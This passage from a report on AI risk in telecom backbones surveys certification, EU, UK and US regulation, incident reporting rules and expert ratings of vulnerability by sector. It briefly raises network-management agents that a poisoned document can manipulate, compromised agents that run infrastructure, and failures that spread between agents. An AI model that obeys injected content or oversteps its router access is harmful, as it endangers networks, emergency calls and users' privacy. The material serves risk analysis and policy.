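TM Forum and the consultancy Accenture are also planning a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification to benchmark carriers' governance and trust procedures, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. A carrier could have excellent procedures and still run an agent that a poisoned document can manipulate, so the certificate would be more informative if it required attack tests. In TelecomTV's *Mauritius Telecom and TM Forum pioneer trusted model-as-a-service for the AI-native telco*, Guy Lupo, who leads the work at TM Forum, says of trust that "it must be demonstrated". An independent test would demonstrate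 it better than a review of written procedures.

### Security duties in the EU and UK

The EU's main law on the security of carriers is the NIS2 Directive of 2022. It requires them to manage risks to their networks through measures such as access control, supplier security and recovery from failures. It sets no special duties for AI, but it defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so an outage caused by an AI error would count if it was serious enough. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and several were late, including Germany, which finished in December 2025.

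The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires carriers to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", defined broadly to include anything that compromises the availability, performance or functionality of a network. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a carrier up to 10 per cent of its turnover. A code of practice gives larger carriers detailed guidance, including on protecting the management plane. A British carrier that gave an AI agent unlimited access to its routers could therefore be in breach, even though the Act does not mention AI.

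### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, a category that covers public telecom networks. Providers must manage risks and build systems that humans can oversee, that record events automatically and that are protected against attacks such as corrupted training data. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

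It is unclear how many management AIs fall into this category. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An AI that detects intruders would therefore usually fall outside the category, and an agent that has become essential to routing traffic might too. But the Act's formal definition also covers components whose failure endangers health and safety, and an agent whose mistake blocks emergency calls might meet it. Carriers and regulators could reasonably disagree about this. Until they settle it, the AI with the most control over a backbone may have fewer legal duties attached to it than a data centre's fire alarm system.

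### The US ruling and its reversal

In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon intrusions, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks. It relied on a 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires carriers to be able to carry out authorised wiretaps and to prevent unauthorised ones. The commission reasoned that a carrier cannot prevent illegal interception if intruders can take over its network. It expected carriers to take basic measures, such as limiting access according to each person's role and strengthening login checks. It also proposed that carriers certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks.

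In November 2025, under a new majority, the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. The majority, including Chairman Brendan Carr, argued that the commission had misread the law, whose text concerns interception on a carrier's own switching premises, not cybersecurity in general. They also thought the duty was too vague to help and preferred rules aimed at specific weaknesses. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to install fixes faster, review who had access, close unnecessary connections and search more actively for intruders.

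Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She argued that the ruling was the commission's only meaningful response to Salt Typhoon and that the commission could not enforce voluntary promises. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed the reversal on similar grounds.

The majority may be right about the 1994 law and still have left a gap, because carriers could need a duty that the law does not authorise. The voluntary approach would be easier to defend if outsiders could check the results, but AT&T and Verizon have refused to give Cantwell the assessments of their networks. Because of the reversal, no general FCC rule requires a carrier to limit the access that AI management agents have to its routers, although carriers must still prevent unauthorised wiretaps.

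### Gaps in ten countries' laws

*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI laws as of mid-2025 in ten countries: Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria, the UK and the US. It found that telecom laws rarely address AI failures. Japan's does not require carriers to be able to explain why an AI routed traffic a particular way. India's 2023 Act, one of the newest, lets the government set security standards but includes none for AI.

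Different authorities handle different laws. In Brazil, one regulator oversees telecoms and another oversees personal data, so an AI that uses both kinds of data could be overseen by neither.

The study probably overstates the gap because it looks mainly for provisions that deal with AI, while broad laws such as the UK's can cover an AI's mistakes without mentioning AI. Reporting rules illustrate both the usefulness and the limits of such general duties.

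| Rule | What a company must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2024 emergency plan | Major data security incidents | 2 hours |
| US outage rules | Large phone outages | 2 hours |
| India's 2024 telecom security rules | Security incidents | 6 hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Significant incidents, deliberate or not | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure involving high-risk AI | 2 days |

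The evening overload in the sample change might be too small to report under any of these rules. Nobody would report the copied traffic until someone discovered it. If engineers noticed either flaw and reversed the change within minutes, other carriers using the same agent would probably never hear about it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend that telecom laws require companies to report AI incidents, and that each country keep a record of them and share anonymised data abroad. They also want international protocols for testing AI during simulated network disruptions. The lead author works for India's telecom ministry, so he may be more confident than carriers that regulators can run such a scheme well. Carriers would worry about exposing their weaknesses and might report only what they could not hide. Even an incomplete record would be useful, because there is almost no public data on how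 often AI makes a bad change to a carrier's network.

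## Whether telecoms is the most severe sector for AI risk

No published rating seems to rank telecom backbones, or telecoms as a whole, as the most severe sector for AI risk. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey in which AI experts placed a group of industries that includes telecoms among the most vulnerable. Several other ratings cover telecoms by name, but they concern cybersecurity in general rather than AI risk. Telecoms has a strong claim to be the worst sector for secret interception, but a weaker claim than electricity to be the worst for disruption.

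The ratings are easy to misread because they measure different things. Criticality is how much society depends on a sector. Vulnerability is how exposed the sector is to a danger and how much the danger would damage it. Severity is how bad the resulting harm would be. A film studio might be extremely vulnerable to AI that generates video, but few people would be harmed if it closed for a week. A national backbone is critical whether or not it uses AI. A ranking of AI risk would also have to account for how likely AI is to cause the harm.

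### What 272 experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts scored how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to 24 risks, such as fraud, loss of privacy and cyberattacks, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Across most risks, they judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

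The study's supplement confirms that "information" includes telecoms, along with publishing, film and sound recording, broadcasting and data processing. The experts gave the whole group one score per risk, so a newspaper struggling with fake stories gets the same rating as a carrier whose routers an intruder controls. Electricity is in a different group, with shops, transport and warehouses.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study of what large companies disclose about AI, lists the median scores for several groups. The table counts these scores for 23 risks, leaving out the welfare of AI systems, which the experts interpreted inconsistently.

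| Group of industries | Risks scored 5 | Risks scored 4 or 4.5 | Risks scored 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, including telecoms | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Finance and insurance | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Trade, transport and utilities, including electricity | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | 1 | 0 | 22 |

For cyberattacks and for security flaws in AI systems, the information group, which includes telecoms, scored 5 and the group that includes electricity scored 4. This doesn't show that phone networks are more vulnerable than power grids, because shops and warehouses may have lowered the electricity group's score, and media and software companies may have raised the telecoms group's score. The scale also stops at 5, so it can't separate sectors that score 5 on almost every risk.

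The study also defined the vulnerability of companies and other actors as their exposure to AI and the harm they would suffer themselves. A backbone matters mainly because its failure harms everyone else, and a vulnerability score could miss much of that harm.

### Severity belongs to risks, not sectors

The experts did rate severity, but they rated it for each risk and not for each sector. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, publishes the question, which asks how likely each level of harm from a named risk would be over the next five years. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by those points. For example, an expert who gave the levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points would produce a score of

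(1 × 5 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 35 + 4 × 30 + 5 × 20) / 100 = 3.5

The panel's average for "weapons and cyberattacks" was almost the same, at 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this risk at 21 per cent if companies and governments took no new steps, and at 12 per cent if they took practical ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The category ranges from biological weapons to malware, so the 21 per cent does not show how much danger the experts saw in attacks on phone networks.

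Some examples in the severity scale fit telecoms. A nationwide internet blackout is at level 4 ("severe"), alongside several cities without power. Level 5 starts with several countries without power. For privacy, level 4 covers breaches that affect more than a million people, so Salt Typhoon's theft of call records would qualify. Level 5 requires a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. These examples are not the experts' findings, because the researchers wrote them into the survey, adapting earlier scales, to help experts answer consistently.

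The panelists were also AI risk specialists who were not chosen for their knowledge of telecoms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than other experts do, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Australia's Commonwealth Bank funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the analysis.

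### How much US officials write about each sector

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the Delphi scores with 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and proposed bills. A language model classified how fully each one covered the same 14 sectors and 24 risks.

| Group of industries | Documents that mention it | Documents that describe specific measures for it |
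|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Information, including telecoms | 310 | 139 |
| Trade, transport and utilities, including electricity | 145 | 56 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |

These counts measure official attention rather than danger. A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order, and general laws that never mention AI don't count. The mapping takes its vulnerability scores from the Delphi study, so it isn't independent evidence of how vulnerable telecoms is.

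Hung and colleagues then calculated the gap between vulnerability and attention for each sector and risk:

gap = (*v* − 1) / 4 − *s*

Here *v* is the experts' score, and *s* is the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance scored 5 for fraud, but only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention it, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest gap overall. That does not prove finance needs more rules, since many general laws already govern it.

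The experts gave the information sector a score of 5 for dangers that arise when AI agents interact, such as failures that spread from one agent to another. This result is directly relevant to carriers that run several AI agents together. Only nine of the 684 documents mention these dangers, and only one covers them in detail.

### Ratings that cover telecoms by name

In its annual assessment of 22 sectors and subsectors, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), rates telecoms, banking and electricity as the most critical and also the most mature. Criticality, as it-daily explains, reflects how heavily society and the economy depend on a sector and how quickly people would notice a disruption. Maturity reflects the strength of the laws, companies, authorities and cooperation that protect it. Paganini (2026), in *ENISA NIS360 2026*, lists health, water, rail and space, but not telecoms,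 as the sectors in the agency's "risk zone", where protection lags behind importance. The assessment concerns cybersecurity as a whole, so its high rating of telecoms is evidence that the sector is important but not that AI poses a particular danger to it.

In 2024, the credit rating agency Moody's put telecoms, airlines and power utilities in its highest band for cyber risk, "very high", according to SC Media's *Industries with highest cyber risk unveiled by Moody’s Rating*. Moody's scores each sector on its exposure to attack and its ability to reduce the risk. CyberScoop reports that telecoms moved into the top band partly because its defences were weaker than those of other critical sectors. Moody's attributed higher scores across all sectors mainly to growing digitisation and poor security practices, not AI.

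Both assessments can be right. ENISA covers only the EU and gives credit for good laws and regulators, while Moody's analysts pointed to recent breaches at American carriers. Moody's also writes mainly for investors and lenders, and a quiet theft of call records could be a disaster for customers but cost a carrier's lenders very little.

The telecoms entry in the UK's national risk register, the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, describes a sophisticated attack on a major provider that affects millions of customers. People without a working fixed or mobile connection could not call 999. The disruption could last up to 72 hours, or extend to weeks or months, and full repairs could take years. The entry doesn't mention AI, but it warns that misconfiguration and software failures could cause similar disruption. An AI that manages a network could cause either. The register's main chart averages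 this scenario with other cyberattacks on infrastructure, so it does not show whether officials consider an attack on telecoms worse than one on electricity.

By January 2024, US federal agencies had written 17 assessments of AI risk, covering all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including communications, and one subsector. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed them in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). It found that every assessment identified uses of AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires estimating both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do. All but one left out likelihood. The agencies had only 90 days to do the work, and GAO did not say which sectors' assessments were better. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required the assessments.

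The assessments did not include likelihoods, so nobody could have used them to rank the sectors. Academic work has not ranked them either. Thapa and colleagues covered communications, energy, water, transport, health care and finance, but they chose these six to represent different conditions, not to find the sector with the most severe risk.

### Why telecoms could be the worst

Many other sectors stop working properly when telecoms fails. The Rogers outage stopped debit card payments across Canada, and the attack on Kyivstar disrupted air-raid warnings. A fault at a large carrier can affect banks, hospitals and emergency services at once, whereas one at a bank mostly affects that bank's customers. Engineers also need phones to repair other infrastructure.

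Attacks on telecoms can also stay hidden longer than attacks on most infrastructure. People notice a power cut immediately, and engineers start to fix it. An intruder who copies calls without interrupting them can continue for months, as in Greece, and the victims can't take precautions because they don't know about the theft. Other sectors hold secrets too, but few companies besides carriers can see whom millions of people contact and where they are.

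Governments may also be more willing to spy on a phone network than to black out a country. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that fear of retaliation or escalation seems to discourage the most capable states from attacking the grid outside a war. Salt Typhoon's campaign shows much less restraint about espionage. A single act of spying does less harm than a blackout, but if states spy regularly and avoid attacking the grid, spying could do more damage over ten years.

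These arguments mostly concern carriers in general, not the danger that AI would add.

### The power grid as a comparison

Electricity is the strongest candidate for a sector where disruption would be worse than in telecoms, because telecoms depends on it. Carriers have batteries and generators, but these eventually run out of charge or fuel. When the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, many people lost mobile service over the next few hours. Grid operators also use communications links to control equipment, but many have their own networks and can run some equipment by hand. A long national blackout would therefore almost certainly cause a telecoms outage, but the reverse would usually not happen.

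GovAI estimates that an attack on the US grid would need to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is

100 million × 7 = 700 million person-days

or about $143 per person per day. GovAI calls this four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If disruption means people multiplied by days, the largest recorded attack on a grid caused about 70,000 person-days of it.

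The worst attack on telecoms, against Kyivstar, caused 48 million person-days of disruption if the carrier's 24 million subscribers lost service for an average of two days. That is nearly 700 times as much as the largest attack on a grid caused. Attackers have therefore come much closer to a national disaster in telecoms than in electricity. But a day without one carrier is much less harmful than a day without power, because customers can switch to a rival network and have no such alternative to the grid.

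Suppose a day without any phone or internet service costs a quarter as much as a day without power, or about $36 per person. Then 100 million people would have to lose service for four weeks to reach $100 billion. An outage that cut off 20 million people for three days, closer to the UK scenario, would cost

20 million × 3 × $36 ≈ $2.2 billion

On the Delphi study's scale, that is severe but not catastrophic. The quarter is only an assumption, and a much longer outage could change the result. Still, a telecoms outage would have to cost more per day than an electricity outage, or last longer, to cause greater financial damage to the same number of people.

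GovAI found that the main difficulty in attacking a power grid was coordinating different skills across dozens to hundreds of targets, not any single technical obstacle. The attackers would have to either destroy equipment or start a spreading blackout and keep it going. Disabling one telecoms carrier might take less coordination than blacking out a large part of the grid, because a carrier's management plane already reaches thousands of routers. A national telecoms outage, however, would usually require attacks on several carriers.

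GovAI's estimate covers people who use AI to attack a grid, not a compromised AI that already runs one. It therefore helps show how large the harm could be, but not how likely this kind of failure is. GovAI also thinks attacks that cause $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier, and that this may be a more useful warning level for AI developers.

### Recovery and deaths

Most telecoms outages are reversible, and even Kyivstar restored its main services in just over a week. An attack that physically damages the grid could take longer to repair, because large transformers can take a year or more to replace. Telecoms recovery could also take longer if attackers destroy a carrier's backups, and restoring service does not reverse the theft of data.

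Failures in other sectors can also kill people more directly. A hospital AI that recommends the wrong treatment can harm a patient within minutes, and a water system can poison the people who drink from it. The Delphi panel rated health care highly vulnerable to excessive reliance on AI, partly because medical failures harm people immediately. One panelist described how AI could help someone manipulate a person with access to critical infrastructure, and gave hospitals, the electric grid and water systems as examples of where this could cause serious physical harm.

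Telecoms failures can kill too, usually by delaying help. Australian officials linked deaths to the emergency calls that failed in Optus's September 2025 outage. But a missed call is generally fatal only if the person is already in danger, which limits deaths from a short outage. A longer outage during a war or natural disaster could be far worse, because many people would need warnings and rescue at the same time.

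A new survey could test the claim about telecoms directly, but it would have to separate carriers from publishers and power companies from shops. It could then ask network engineers, grid operators and AI specialists about the same failure in each sector, such as an attacker taking over an AI that controls equipment. They would need to estimate likelihood, deaths, financial losses and loss of privacy separately. Even then, the ranking would depend on how many stolen call records someone considers as bad as one death. Saeri and colleagues faced a similar problem when they put deaths, lost privacy and damage to democracy on one scale, and they concede that harms at the same level may not be equally bad.
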